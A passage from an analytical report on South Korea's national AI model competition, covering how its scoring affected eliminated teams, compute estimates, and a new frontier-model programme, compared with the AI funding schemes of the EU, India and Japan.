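The user category carried the fewest points but had the widest gap between teams, so it could do the most to separate them. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that 49 people who use AI professionally controlled 15 of the category's 25 points, and about 185 members of the public controlled the other ten. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the public's marks were not decisive. If so, the 49 professional users may have had more influence than the best-known international index.

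Motif filed an objection, asking for detailed scores and an explanation. As *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports, the company complained that its lead of 16 index points over LG had shrunk to about four in a component worth 25. That is what happens if the ministry simply treats the index as a mark out of 100:

25 × (47 − 31) ÷ 100 = 4.0

No model in the world came near 100, so this method squeezes the teams together. If the ministry had marked each model against the best score of 63, the lead would have been:

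25 × (47 − 31) ÷ 63 ≈ 6.3

By the same method, Motif would have gained about 1.5 points on Upstage and 1.8 on SK Telecom. Officials called the margin of elimination narrow, but without the totals, nobody outside the ministry can tell whether these gains would have changed the result.

The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the criteria in advance and that it wanted models people could use. It had deliberately raised the weight that experts gave to usability. It withheld individual scores to avoid harming the companies. Motif also asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, which is a fair question because SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea and Motif is not.

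The choice depended on the government's aim, which more tests could not have settled. A government that wanted the most capable model would have kept Motif, while one that wanted products for industry and the public had reason to prefer the others. The ministry could have made its decision more convincing by hiding the models' names from users and publishing the totals, though this would have reduced the companies' privacy.

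**The target.** The index scores did more damage to the programme's goal than to any single team. Money Today estimated that a model needed more than 57 points to reach 95% of the leading models' performance, and none of the Korean models came within ten points of that. Second-hand estimates of hardware could have warned the ministry earlier. It planned to give each of the two finalists 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. If these are Nvidia B200s, each capable of about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and they run at a third of that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take:

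10^26 ÷ (1,000 × 4.5 × 10^15 × 1/3) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds

Matching a size that xAI had reached by February 2025 would take a little over two years. Companies could add their own chips, and Motif's score shows how much a small team can achieve with efficient methods. Even so, officials could have made this calculation when they set the target.

Ryu defended the design by asking what expert could have predicted a year like 2026. He told reporters that when the project began, Korea was severely short of GPUs and few of its companies were trying to build their own models. The government knew these basic facts, which supported its decision to start, but it had not anticipated how quickly foreign developers would improve.

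In October the ministry announced a second programme, this time to build a model at the level of the world's best. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reported that the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. Some 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion won would buy training data. The government would take shares in return, and companies would have to match the government's investment. The planned public investment is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure each month in the third quarter of 2026.

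The ministry plans to choose one lead developer by tender, possibly in February 2027 (The Standard, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*). A single company, a consortium or a new joint company may apply. The two winners of the existing competition will not automatically receive the money, but they can join the new programme or adapt their models for particular industries (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*).

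For this decision, the ministry consulted in May and June with about ten experts from major AI firms, who agreed that Korea needed investment on an entirely different scale, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The companies in the competition gave Ryu the same advice. They know best what training a large model takes, but they would also be the likely recipients of the money. The index scores were independent evidence that the existing approach had fallen short, but they did not show that five or fifty times the money would be enough.

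Critics quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubted that South Korea needed both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expected companies and public bodies to switch to a stronger model once one existed, leaving little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal and timetable first, because the leading model will have changed by next year.

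The 2027 budget, which the National Assembly passed in early December, includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*. That is close to what the ministry had sought, though the published summary does not name the new programme.

### Europe, India and Japan

European, Indian and Japanese officials have also favoured models for their own languages and industries, and have chosen recipients mainly from written proposals.

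| Programme | Models favoured | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Large AI Grand Challenge (2024) | Large models from European start-ups | Four winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours on public supercomputers | Tilde, a Latvian winner, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU, from 2025) | Open models covering all official EU languages | €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million came from an EU programme | Project runs until 2028 |
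| IndiaAI Mission (from 2024) | Models for Indian languages and needs | Subsidised GPUs, including 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months for Sarvam AI | Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 |
| GENIAC (Japan, from 2024) | Japanese-language and specialised models | Subsidies for computing costs, for 10 projects in the first round and 24 in the third | Preferred Networks' group released a 100-billion-parameter model, among others |

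The EU's larger investment is in computing power for any suitable user. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories" from proposals by groups of member states. These centres, built around public supercomputers, offer start-ups and researchers computing time, data and advice. The Commission also wants up to five gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and has announced a €20 billion fund to help pay for them.

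This approach lets officials avoid choosing a type of model, but they still need to know whether anyone will use the machines. The 76 responses about gigafactories came from prospective builders, not users. Better evidence would include records of how busy the existing AI factories are and how many applicants they turn away, and answers from European developers about why they rent from American cloud companies.

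India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years for models, computing, data, start-ups and other purposes. It invited proposals for foundation models in January 2025 and chose the first developer, Sarvam, that April. Sarvam had already built smaller models for Indian languages, so officials could consider its past work as well as its proposal. By September the government had selected 12 developers.

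The political aim came first in India, as it did in Korea, but the gap in the market was easier to show. Foreign developers train mostly on English and other widely used languages, and officials can test how well a model handles Tamil or Odia without knowing how many companies train models. It is harder to find out whether Indian businesses will choose a domestic model over a stronger foreign one. Foreign models are also getting better at Indian languages, which could shrink the gap before public money has much effect.

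Through GENIAC, Japan's industry ministry has supported recipients ranging from developers of general language models to companies working on medicines or self-driving cars. Outside experts review the proposals. Making small awards to many teams is a sensible way to learn which ones can deliver, since officials see results after several months and can refuse a second award, but the awards are too small to fund a model near the world's best.

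Japan has also moved towards concentrating its funding. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned about 1 trillion yen of support over five years for a new company, backed by SoftBank and others, that would build a very large domestic model. The results of GENIAC could show officials which Japanese teams were capable of working on it. They would be less useful for judging whether Japanese customers would buy the model, and a company that knows the government wants a domestic model has little reason to raise doubts about demand in its application.
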